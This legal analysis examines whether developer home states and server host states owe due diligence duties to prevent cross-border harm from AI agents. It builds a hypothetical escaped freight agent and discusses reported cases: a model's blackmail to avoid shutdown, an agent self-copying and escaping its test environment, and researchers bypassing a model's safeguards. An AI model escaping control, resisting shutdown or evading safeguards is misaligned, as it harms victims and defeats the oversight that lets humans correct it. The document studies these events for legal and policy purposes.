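The United Kingdom argues that because states chose to call norm 13(c) non-binding, their practice cannot yet be enough for a specific customary rule on cyberspace. Customary law requires both general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires that practice. Canada also describes the norm as voluntary, but it does not think that agreement on the norm rules out a binding rule, and it is still studying the matter. Canada is right about the logic, because states can recommend in one document what the law already requires. Still, the choice to call the norm non-binding is fair evidence that the experts could not agree on anything stronger in 2015.

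Israel objects that in environmental law the state usually controls or at least oversees the source of harm, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. It sees voluntary exchanges between national emergency response teams but no wider practice that states regard as a legal obligation.

This objection is weaker for the development of advanced AI than for hacking. A company that trains a large model has offices and employees and uses a lot of electricity, and a government can inspect it much as it inspects a power plant. But once copies are running on strangers' computers, the activity becomes as dispersed as Israel describes.

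China's position on this duty is ambiguous. Its 2021 statement on sovereignty in cyberspace echoes Corfu Channel and uses the mandatory "shall". It provides that no state shall knowingly allow its territory, or facilities and data under its government's control, to be used for ICT activities that "undermine national security or interests". This is wider than the Corfu Channel rule, which protects the rights of other states. A government could invoke its "interests" against foreign criticism as easily as against a cyber attack. The statement doesn't call the obligation due diligence, specify what a state must do, or mention what a state should have known. Arland could therefore accept the principle and still deny that it had to look for dangerous agents.

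No state that doubted the duty is known to have changed its position since 2025, but the wider debate has moved to the International Law Commission. The United Kingdom told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2025 that it welcomed the Commission's new topic of due diligence, despite concerns about the Commission's workload. Welcoming the study did not commit it to accepting a rule. Ridings, who leads the study, has asked governments for examples of their practice for her second report. The legal committee scheduled its debate on the first report to begin on 26 October 2026.

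Much may depend on how lawyers read the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asks whether the court allowed for a general customary obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests, or kept due diligence as a standard attached to other obligations. The first reading would undermine the United States' claim that no general obligation exists. Under the second, an injured state would have to find a separate rule that covers software.

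### Does existing law already cover AI?

Coco and Dias argue that international obligations apply to whatever tools states use or permit, so a rule developed in cases about minefields and smelters applies to AI without new state practice. They also set aside the dispute over what due diligence is by treating it as a standard of care within a patchwork of obligations. On their account, a government can deny that there is a rule called "due diligence" and still have duties under the Corfu Channel and no-harm rules.

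This argument works well against the objections of the United Kingdom and New Zealand, which doubt only a rule specific to cyberspace. Britain would find it hard to deny the general rule because it relied on that rule to win the Corfu Channel case. The argument is weaker against the United States, which found too little state practice to support a general obligation of any kind. Even a technology-neutral rule applies only when its conditions are met, including the state's knowledge, which is harder to prove for a program than for a minefield.

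Coco and Dias address unforeseeable conduct by noting that machine learning is known to make mistakes. For the most dangerous uses, such as AI control of nuclear facilities, they argue that even the slightest chance of error requires the utmost care. The International Law Commission's test is whether a properly informed observer could have foreseen the risk. This gives a government more room to defend itself, because harm alone does not prove that the risk was foreseeable.

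The outcome therefore depends on how precisely the observer must foresee the harm. Nobody could have predicted that the freight agent would switch off the safety limits on Dunmar's cranes. But an observer who knew that in tests the agent had copied itself or used leaked passwords could have predicted that it would break into somebody's computers. The Commission's reservoir example supports the less precise standard, since a dam weakened by an earthquake is a risk even if nobody can tell when it will burst or who will drown.

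Dias extends the argument to AI agents in a Just Security article written for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups. Dias writes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow others to develop or deploy agents in their territory. The duty would protect foreign states, companies and individuals, and would cover both malfunctions and misuse.

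Including development matters because it would give Arland a duty before the agent ever ran in Belmark. This part also has the least state practice behind it, hence the article's "arguably". The article acknowledges that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm and that an agent's actions may be unpredictable. But it cites a report by the developer Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Once a developer has published such a finding, a government can't easily call similar conduct by the same model unforeseeable.

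Writing in March 2026 about states' own use of AI in cyber operations, Marques similarly argues that harm is still foreseeable when an attacker exploits a well-documented weakness in an AI system, though harm from a wholly unprecedented attack might not be. This reasoning is easier to accept for a state that deploys a system than for one that failed to regulate a company, because the deploying state chose to take the risk.

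*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses a different body of law to argue that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It begins with the precautionary principle, under which, in the Rio Declaration's version, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea made precaution part of due diligence, and applied it where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

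Druzin and colleagues also use right-to-life cases to derive a duty to license and supervise dangerous AI development, whether a government or a company carries it out. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a state can violate that duty even if nobody dies. In a 2022 decision on a complaint against Australia, the Committee considered dangers from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the right to life to a natural disaster, a waste site and a reservoir, so the threat need not come from a human attacker.

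Their argument handles unpredictability better than the others, because states adopted the precautionary principle to deal with uncertainty about grave dangers. But its legal basis is disputed, as their footnotes show. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule, and some scholars think the principle applies only to the environment. Others think it allows governments to regulate uncertain risks but does not require them to. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice declined to treat the principle as reversing the burden of proof.

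The right to life also has limits here. In a 1998 case about police protection, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person. Druzin and colleagues argue that a wider test applies to dangers that threaten society at large, and the reservoir and waste cases support them. But those cases concerned people living near the hazard. A court would have to extend them to a new technology and, for victims abroad, accept the contested view that control over the source of harm is enough for jurisdiction.

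The argument also depends on the size of the danger, so it is strongest for models that might cause a catastrophe and weak for a freight agent whose worst foreseeable failure is an accident at a port. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026), argues that states should reformulate due diligence as a broader duty of continuous risk management, with compulsory assessments of high-impact AI systems before any harm occurs. This is a proposal for reform, which suggests that present law does not clearly require such a duty.

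### If the developers' own governments reject the duty

Druzin and colleagues describe AI development as a contest between American companies such as OpenAI and Google and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The United States and China are therefore the home states that matter most. The United States has found no general obligation to prevent harm done through software, and China has left its position vague.

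This weakens any claim that a customary rule already covers AI. When the International Court of Justice looks for custom, it gives particular attention to the practice of the states a rule specially affects, and a duty to regulate AI developers would affect their home states most. A state can also avoid being bound by a customary rule if it objects consistently while the rule is forming. The United States may not have made such an objection, because it said that evidence was lacking but did not refuse ever to be bound.

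The disagreement also affects how an injured state may respond. Switzerland, Denmark and the Czech Republic treat a breach of the duty as a wrong that the victim may respond to. Switzerland and Denmark expressly allow countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender comply. France also allows them but says that a breach of this duty alone does not justify force. If Dunmar suspended a trade agreement to put pressure on Arland, and Arland did not accept the duty, Arland would see the suspension as an unprovoked breach of the agreement and might retaliate.

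Dunmar's safest course is to send a formal warning, because even the United States accepts that a state "must" take reasonable steps once it has notice of harmful activity coming from its territory. A warning would do little against an attack that is over in minutes, but it would help if the copy kept breaking into other ports. It would also work better against Corvia than against Arland, since the copy runs on Corvian computers and Arland could reply that nothing harmful is coming from its territory. If the law went no further, the first duty to act would fall on Corvia, while Arland, whose company built the agent, could wait for a complaint.

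## Does the developer's home state owe the duty?

Arland has little excuse for waiting until Dunmar complains, because it could have acted before any stray copy existed. The company designed and tested the freight agent in Arland and decided there to release it. Arland's courts can fine the company or jail its managers. Belmark could learn of the agent only once it was running on rented servers, and Corvia only once a copy had arrived.

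Developing and releasing a model are activities in themselves, and the company carried them out in Arland, so this argument does not depend on the disputed word "planned" in article 2(d) of the 2001 articles. Much of a state's work under the articles also comes at this early stage. Under articles 6 and 7, a hazardous activity needs the state of origin's permission before it begins, and the state must first assess the harm it might do abroad. The operator needs new permission for a major change, and the International Law Commission gave the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity as an example. If the operator breaks the conditions of its permission, the state must respond, if necessary by withdrawing it.

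A model's release suits this system well because, until then, the developer usually controls every copy of the weights, so a government can ask for test results, demand changes or refuse permission. Dunmar would still have to show that the customary rule covers software. Arland could also reply that authority over a company's offices differs from power over a product used worldwide, but events in the United States in June 2026 make that reply hard to believe.

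### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

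Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. A Canadian on a work visa in California had to lose access while an American in Sydney could keep it, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, three Australian academics, point out that cloud providers know where their users are but not their citizenship, and that users can disguise even their location. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all users worldwide.

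The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including smaller and older ones, could write the same exploit.

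On 26 June Lutnick exempted about 100 organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, after it had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had agreed to steps against misuse, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), and had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government early access to powerful new models and quick warnings of serious bypasses. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which changes had met the department's concerns, particularly about foreigners. Since foreigners regained access when everyone else did, the government probably cared more about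 the safeguards than about nationality.

The episode is good evidence that a developer's home state has the practical power to stop its models abroad. Within hours, one letter to one company stopped people in every country from using the models, and no American official had to enter a foreign data centre or ask another government for help. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that control lay entirely within American jurisdiction, wherever the users were. Whether lawyers call this jurisdiction or control, Arland can't plausibly claim it was unable to stop its company's agent in Belmark.

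A home state can also know a great deal about an AI system's dangers. American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models. A government with such access would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about a danger its own tests had revealed.

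However, Lutnick's stated purpose was to protect American national security, not to fulfil a duty to other countries. His order would have left an American free to use Fable 5 against a foreign port. The order shows what a home state can do, but it is not evidence that the United States believes international law requires it to act.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it inform a company that it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Officials had sent such "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced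 chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

The main doubt is whether a foreigner who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Commerce Department treated the remote use of software as outside its export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to do so.

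The department's best reply is that access to a model might slowly transfer the technology through distillation, in which a rival laboratory asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

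The letter was also unusually broad. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned. The dispute therefore ended without a ruling on the department's power.

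These doubts about whether Congress had given the Commerce Department this power matter less for the duty of prevention than for American law. Few would dispute that international law lets the United States regulate an American company, and since the *Alabama* arbitration a government cannot excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own statutes. A tribunal might excuse an official who hesitated on the first night because the statute was unclear, but it would be less likely to excuse a legislature that left the statute unclear for years.

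Export law fits model weights much better than remote use. Rozenshtein describes weights as the technology itself, and sending the file abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. A general rule from the last days of the Biden administration controlled exports of advanced models' weights. The Trump administration abandoned it in 2025, even though a home state loses most of its power once the weights are transferred. A year later, the United States improvised a control on remote use, although the developer can switch off that use at any time.

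The order also did not create a system of prior authorisation like the one in article 6. Kessler told the committee that the current framework was a presidential order of June 2026, under which developers may choose to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. That threat may well persuade a large American company to cooperate. But a developer can still release a model first, and the weights may be public before a letter arrives.

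### The order worked because Anthropic still ran the models

Anthropic could obey Lutnick's instructions because every customer's request went to computers run by Anthropic or a cloud company working with it. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, or a thief had copied them, other people could have kept running the model even if Anthropic followed the instructions fully. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), a security researcher recalls that American attempts to restrict the export of encryption software in the 1990s generally failed.

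A similar order from Arland would have stopped the freight agent in Belmark, where the company held the account and could shut the agent down, but it would not have affected the copy on the university's computers in Corvia. The order is therefore strong evidence for a duty that covers development, release and the developer's own running of the model. It does not support a duty to stop copies the developer no longer controls.

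### If the company is registered in one country and works in another

A company may be registered in one state and do its dangerous work in another. Suppose the freight company has only a letterbox in Arland, while a subsidiary in Elmora, another invented country, trains the model and employs all the engineers. Arland could fairly object to being held responsible just because the company is registered there.

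The traditional rule on corporate nationality does not settle this question, because it developed to stop several governments from bringing claims over the same injury to a company. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company registered in Canada as Canadian, although it operated in Spain and, according to Belgium, had mostly Belgian shareholders. Belgium therefore could not sue Spain on the shareholders' behalf. The rule does not mean that only the state of registration has to supervise what the company does to others.

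Human rights law uses a wider test. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the UN expert body that monitors the treaty on those rights, sets it out in *General comment No. 24* (2017). A state may regulate a company that is incorporated under its laws, or that has its statutory seat, central administration or principal place of business there. One company can therefore have two or three home states. That does no harm when the aim is to ensure that at least one government oversees the company, though it would be awkward if the aim were to choose one government to sue on its behalf.

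The Committee also says the home state should require a parent company to use its best efforts to make its subsidiaries and business partners, including those registered abroad, respect people's rights. For an AI developer, this could mean a rule against letting any subsidiary release a model before testing it or keep weights in poorly guarded storage.

Placing the duty on the state where the parent company is registered is useful only if the parent makes the decisions on security and release. If managers in Arland choose the release date and control access to the weights, the chips' location in Elmora matters little, because an order to those managers protects every copy the company has. If the engineers in Elmora hold the weights and can release them without asking anyone, Elmora is the home state in substance, and registration in Arland is only a weak connection. A court should therefore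 look for the people who decide on security and release. Registration is still a useful fallback because it gives at least one government the power to demand information and impose fines.

### Are states obliged to control their companies' conduct abroad?

The same general comment contains the most explicit statement of a home state's duty. A state breaches the treaty if it fails to take reasonable measures that could have prevented its company from violating rights abroad. It remains responsible even if other causes contributed, or if it did not foresee a violation that was reasonably foreseeable. Arland could not avoid responsibility under this test by blaming the leaked password or the university's poor security.

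The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights argues partly from the treaty's text, which refers to international cooperation and, apart from one article on primary education, does not confine a state's obligations to its territory or jurisdiction. The Committee also relies on the customary rule against letting one's territory be used to damage another state. In its General Comment 36 of 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee took a similar position on the right to life. It held that states must regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. Dunmar would have trouble showing that the impact was direct, because the causal chain from the company's office to the falling container runs through an escape, a university's computers and a break-in.

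Both statements are contested. General comments carry weight as interpretations, but they do not bind states. The Human Rights Council endorsed the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. According to the commentary on those principles, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad, although it allows them to.

The two main home states of AI developers, the United States and China, have also each ratified only one of the two treaties. The United States has not ratified the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, and it reads the treaty that protects the right to life as covering only people within its own territory. China has ratified the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights but has only signed the one that protects the right to life. Dunmar would therefore be unwise to base its case on either committee.

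But the objection is to a duty to regulate what companies do in other countries, and Arland's main failures happened at home. It did not ask for test results, inspect the company's security or set conditions for release, and it could have done all three without any power in Belmark or Corvia. The Committee itself maintains that a state that makes a parent company supervise its subsidiaries affects events abroad without exercising jurisdiction there. The no-harm rule supports Dunmar's complaint more directly, since it has always concerned activities that a state allows on its own soil and that cause damage elsewhere.

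### Does the duty end when control ends?

Arland's best defence is that it could do nothing about the copy in Corvia. That may be true, and due diligence never requires the impossible, but the defence applies only to Arland's conduct after the copy left. Dunmar can complain separately about the months before, when Arland had full authority over the company and the company had full control of the weights.

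The *Alabama* arbitration is the best authority for treating the periods before and after departure separately. American diplomats warned the British government while a yard near Liverpool was still building the *Alabama*. The government decided too late to detain the ship, which sailed in July 1862. It took on its guns near the Azores and spent almost two years capturing American merchant ships at sea. The arbitrators held Britain responsible because it had not acted in time. They also found that Britain's later efforts to catch the ship were too feeble to release the country from "the responsibility already incurred".

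That case concerned a neutral state's duties in wartime, and the two governments had agreed on the rules by treaty beforehand, so it is an analogy for AI rather than a binding precedent. Still, the reasoning fits other cross-border harm. Canada could no longer control the fumes from Trail by the time they reached American farms, and Switzerland accepted responsibility for chemicals that had already flowed down the Rhine. If loss of control were a defence, almost every state the no-harm rule was meant to bind would escape responsibility.

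The timing also protects Arland, because the properly informed observer test is based on what could have been known at the time of the activity. If careful testing before release would have found nothing, Arland was not careless just because the agent later learned to bypass security.

Unlike fumes, which drift without help, a copy of a model needs another country's computers and electricity, and sometimes a person who decides to run it. Arland will therefore argue that Corvia or a thief caused the harm. That argument may affect the remedy more than the finding of breach. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide but awarded no compensation, because nobody had proved that Serbian action would have averted the massacre. Dunmar could likewise win a ruling against Arland and receive no money for the dead dockworkers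 or the closed port.

Arland still owes some duty after the weights have left, but only to do what it still can. Article 16 requires contingency plans before an emergency, and article 17 requires the state of origin to notify states likely to be affected "without delay", which the Commission explained as meaning immediately upon learning of the emergency. Arland can also still order the company to hand over technical details, cancel passwords the agent knew, and stop running other copies with the same fault.

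### A theft of weights

Suppose criminals copy the freight agent's weights from the company's storage in Arland, remove the agent's safeguards and use it from Corvia to extort money from ports. Eight months earlier, a consultant had warned the company that one employee's password gave access to everything in that storage. Arland has no law on the security of weights, and no official had asked about it.

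Arland could hardly call the theft unforeseeable. The American government treated mere access to Fable 5 by foreigners as a national security risk, and stolen weights are far more dangerous than access because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. A properly informed government in late 2026 should know this. Arland could have required basic security and sent an inspector at modest cost. It had already failed to do so when the criminals logged in, and their later success does not excuse that failure.

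The legal link between that failure and the extortion of the ports is weaker. The thieves chose to attack, much as a government chooses to use stockpiled weapons, and the Commission excluded that kind of consequence from its articles. *Corfu Channel* also fits poorly, because the attacks came from Corvia and only the theft took place in Arland. Dunmar's best precedent is again the *Alabama*, whose crew also chose their victims. But the law of neutrality was meant to keep warships from people who would use them, so a court would have to decide that a duty to guard weights has the same purpose. That seems right for a model with dangerous hacking skills but doubtful for a freight agent of ordinary ability.

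After the theft, Arland should investigate, prosecute anyone within its reach and warn other governments. If the company kept quiet for three weeks to protect its share price, Arland could say that it did not know. That answer is weak if Arland never required developers to report stolen weights. The Commission expected states to set up suitable monitoring mechanisms, and a reporting rule is among the least burdensome.

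### An escape

The freight agent's own escape gives Dunmar a better case under the 2001 articles, if they cover software at all. No criminal made a decision, so the accident looks more like an explosion in the stockpile than a use of the weapons. Suppose the company's engineers had twice seen the agent copy itself to another machine during tests, and had filed a report that no law required them to send to the government. An authorisation procedure would have put that report before an official before the release. Dunmar's main complaint is that Arland had no such procedure.

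Real escapes have made this harder to dismiss as speculation. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a pre-release OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of its test environment and hacked a technology start-up. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, identifies the victim as Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and reports that the agent roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would let an American cybersecurity agency order developers to install means of slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems. CyberScoop doubts that the fix is so simple. Such a switch would help while an escaped agent still runs on computers its developer can reach, but it has the same limit as Lutnick's letter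 once the agent has copied its weights to someone else's machine.

Arland's responsibility for the hours after the copy reached Corvia depends on what the company's records showed and who was reading them. Suppose they recorded a very large transfer to a foreign university at two in the morning, and the container fell at noon. In Corfu Channel, less than two hours passed between the look-out's report and the first explosion, and the court still expected a warning. Ten hours would be more than enough time to telephone one. If an engineer saw the transfer and told the ministry, and the ministry waited until Monday to act, Arland committed a new breach in addition to the earlier one. If nobody was watching the records, the complaint rests on Arland's earlier failure to require monitoring.

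It is less clear which states Arland should have warned. Article 17 is written for a state that knows which other states are likely to be affected. Arland would have known that the copy was in Corvia, but not that it would attack a port in Dunmar. The sensible course is to tell Corvia at once, because it can disconnect the machines, and to send a general alert to other governments. The Commission pointed to the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which lists what a warning should contain: the time and place, the cause, the likely course of events and the protective measures under way. An equivalent warning about an escaped agent would give the version of the model, where the agent went, which passwords and tools it had, what it was trying to do and how to recognise it on a computer.

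Arland may be reluctant to share all of this. Article 14 lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and the details of an advanced model may fall under both exceptions. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as the circumstances allow. Arland can describe the copy well enough to help Corvia find it without revealing the weights or the training method, so it could rarely justify withholding everything. This part of the duty lasts as long as Arland or its company knows something useful that the governments dealing with the copy do not.

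## Do the states that host the servers owe it?

Arland can order its company to stop the agent, but the servers are in Belmark. Belmark's police can enter the data centre and cut the power without the company's passwords or Arland's permission. The International Law Commission also treated territory as the dominant test, so a claim against Belmark looks easier than one against Arland. This section first assumes that the agent never copied itself to Corvia and broke into Dunmar's port directly from the rented servers.

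The most detailed rules for host states are rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 of 2017, in which about twenty experts described how existing law applies to cyber operations. Jensen (2018), *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by one of the experts, explains their method. Every expert had to agree to each rule, and the commentary records their disagreements. More than fifty governments discussed the draft at meetings arranged by the Netherlands, but the manual is the experts' opinion and isn't legally binding. Governments that doubt such a duty exists in cyberspace can therefore reject both rules.

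### Which servers and which harm the rules cover

Under rule 6, a state must take care that nobody uses its territory, or "cyber infrastructure under its governmental control", for operations that affect other states' rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. The rule covers the rented servers because they are in Belmark, whoever owns them. It covers infrastructure abroad only if a government controls it. Couzigou, in *Securing Cyber Space*, gives the examples of a military installation in a foreign country and diplomatic premises. The rented servers do not bring Arland within the rule, because the freight company is not a government. For commercial AI, rule 6 therefore applies to the host state and largely not to the home state.

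It is less clear that an agent's unplanned break-in is a "cyber operation". The manual mentions autonomous programs in its definitions, but it does not examine what their autonomy means for the law, as Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) observe in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. Couzigou defines "cyber operation" broadly enough to include accidents and technical failures. NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a worked example for government lawyers, has a test that suits AI better than the United Nations norm on "internationally wrongful acts". The test is whether the operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out itself. Belmark's government could not lawfully switch off the safety limits on a foreign port's cranes, so the break-in meets this test even though no state was behind it.

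The experts took their threshold of harm, serious consequences, from the *Trail Smelter* case. A minority preferred "significant" or "substantial" harm, which would have been easier to prove. Denmark has since adopted "significant", meaning more than inconvenience or minor disruption. The experts could not say exactly what makes a consequence serious, but two deaths and a port closed for nine days would qualify on any reading.

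Harm that comes from several countries at once is a harder case. Suppose the company runs the agent on servers in six countries, and together they send Dunmar's booking system so many requests that it collapses. The experts refused to add up such contributions, so each host state could argue that its share was too small to matter. Patrick (2019), in *Debugging the Tallinn Manual 2.0's Application of the Due Diligence Principle*, objects that this leaves victims without a remedy against botnets, networks of hijacked devices spread over many countries.

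Patrick's objection is convincing for AI agents too. A government with three hijacked washing machines on its territory should not have to pay for a worldwide attack, but due diligence would only require it to disconnect them. Counting the total harm would give many host states a duty, and most would have to do little to meet it.

### When does a host know?

Belmark has a duty under rule 6 only if it knows or should have known of the operation. The experts added that a state need not monitor its networks. If it does monitor them, what it could see there is relevant to whether it knew.

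Together, these two points give states a reason not to find out what happens on their networks. Couzigou would presume that a state has this knowledge if it guards its networks intensively, so a government that invests in detection takes on more duties than one that does not. Patrick calls this incentive perverse. One remedy is to judge a government by the equipment it could reasonably have had, but the experts rejected any obligation for states to improve their ability to detect attacks.

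*Scenario 06* partly closes this gap. An aircraft crashes after someone tampers with an airport's air traffic control system, and investigators trace the operation to servers in another country. The victim state asks that country to shut the servers down and gets no answer. The host state has advanced detection capabilities and has ignored several earlier requests from other governments. NATO CCDCOE treats these facts as a strong sign that the host should have known of the operation before the crash, and finds that it would have known once the request arrived.

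The simplest way for Dunmar to show that Belmark knew is therefore to send it a precise request. If the request gives the network address that the attack came from and the time, the cloud company can usually match them to a customer, and Belmark can no longer say that it knew nothing. But Jensen points out that a host is likely to learn of an operation only after the victim has suffered enough harm to investigate and trace it, so Belmark's duty would begin only after the dockworkers had died.

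### What a host must do once it knows

Rule 7 requires a state to take "all measures that are feasible in the circumstances" to end the operation. Belmark may choose its means, such as ordering the cloud company to suspend the account, sending police to the building, or in some cases just warning the target. Patrick reports that the experts would let a host delay if that would end the operation more effectively, for instance by giving investigators time to find every server involved. A state without the necessary skills may have to hire a private firm.

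Belmark might reply that its law gives officials no power over private servers. The host in *Scenario 06* makes the same argument, and NATO CCDCOE rejects it because gaps in domestic law do not excuse a breach of international law. Yet on Patrick's reading of the manual, a state need not remove such legal obstacles in advance. The two positions are compatible but awkward together. Belmark would do nothing wrong by leaving its officials without the power to shut down servers, but would be at fault once Dunmar's request arrived, when there would be no time to pass a law. The *Alabama* award supports a more sensible approach, in which Belmark should give an official the power to order a shutdown before anyone needs it.

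Under the manual, a host state's duty before an attack is very limited. According to the commentary, "the term 'prevent' in this context means 'stop'". Before an operation starts, Belmark must act only if it is reasonably sure that someone has already taken material steps towards it. It need not strengthen its networks, even if it knows that they are vulnerable or that attackers have misused them before. If Belmark suspended the agent's account an hour after Dunmar's call, it would probably have met its obligations under both rules.

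### Why the no-harm rule expects more

The no-harm rule is wider because a foreseeable risk is enough to trigger it. If the International Law Commission's requirements on assessing and permitting hazardous activities applied to software, Belmark might have to ask what AI systems its data centres were running before any of those systems broke into a port. The Tallinn experts took their threshold of harm from environmental law, but not its duty to assess risks in advance.

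Jensen lists several ways in which cyber operations differ from pollution. Pollution is often easier to see and trace. It often damages the host state on its way to the neighbour, which gives the host its own reason to act. The states involved usually share a border and other interests, and governments rarely pollute through proxies so that they can deny it. Jensen uses these differences to show how little help victims of cyber operations get, but they also help explain why a duty to prevent such operations is harder to apply.

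Some of these differences matter less for AI data centres. A hacker with a laptop can work from any flat in Belmark, and the government would have to watch everybody to catch every hacker. A data centre full of AI chips is a large building with a grid connection and planning permission, and Belmark may have only a handful. But Jensen's point about local damage still holds, because Belmark gets jobs and taxes from the building and suffers no damage when an agent inside it disables a crane abroad.

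Several governments say a state's duty goes beyond stopping known operations. Italy expects states to take reasonable measures to "prevent, eliminate or mitigate potentially significant harm". Costa Rica rejects general monitoring but says states must exercise reasonable vigilance over networks and take certain basic protective measures, in line with their capabilities. Denmark refers to measures to "stop or prevent" a harmful act. These statements are too few to displace the Tallinn experts' view, and none of the governments says what a host state must require of a data centre. But they show that a government can reject surveillance of all traffic and still accept some duty to act before an attack.

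For AI, the sensible minimum lies between the two rules. Belmark could require the companies that run large data centres to identify their customers, keep connection records for some months and answer emergency calls at night. None of these measures costs much or exposes the contents of customers' work. A duty to inspect every AI model before it runs in Belmark would be much harder to justify, because Belmark usually lacks the access and expertise that the home state can demand from the developer.

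### States through which traffic only passes

Between Belmark and Dunmar, the agent's commands may pass through cables and exchange points in several other countries. Couzigou argues that these transit states owe the duty too, by analogy with the 1986 *Nicaragua* case, in which the International Court of Justice considered whether Nicaragua had let weapons cross its territory to rebels in El Salvador. Australia's 2017 statement likewise covers acts "originating from or routed through" a state's territory, if the state knows about them and can stop them.

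The analogy is of limited help to a victim. The court did not hold Nicaragua responsible for the arms traffic, partly because smugglers could succeed even against a government that was trying to stop them. Data is harder still to stop, because a command crosses a country in a fraction of a second, usually encrypted and mixed with millions of other people's messages. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether a state may exercise jurisdiction over data that only passes through its territory, and if it may not, it can hardly have a duty to intercept that data.

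The agent might rent a small server in a third country and relay all its commands through it to hide where they come from. That country can disconnect this one identifiable machine once it receives a warning, so for this purpose the country is a host like Belmark. The states whose cables only carry the traffic could do little more than block an address, and the agent could quickly change its route.

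### What a data centre operator can see

Belmark's government normally cannot see what happens on the servers, so it would have to get much of its information from the company that runs them. A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling may see little more than how much electricity each tenant uses. A cloud company that rents out its own machines knows the customer's name and payment details, the number and type of chips, the hours of use, and how much data goes to which network addresses. It does not usually look at what the customer's programs are doing. If the customer uses a ready-made AI service run by the cloud company, the company can scan the requests and answers for abuse.

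These records reveal the training of a large model more clearly than its use. A training run may keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic among them. A single agent may need only a few chips, and to the cloud company it can look like a customer service chatbot. The company cannot tell from the bill that the freight agent has stopped booking cargo and started guessing passwords.

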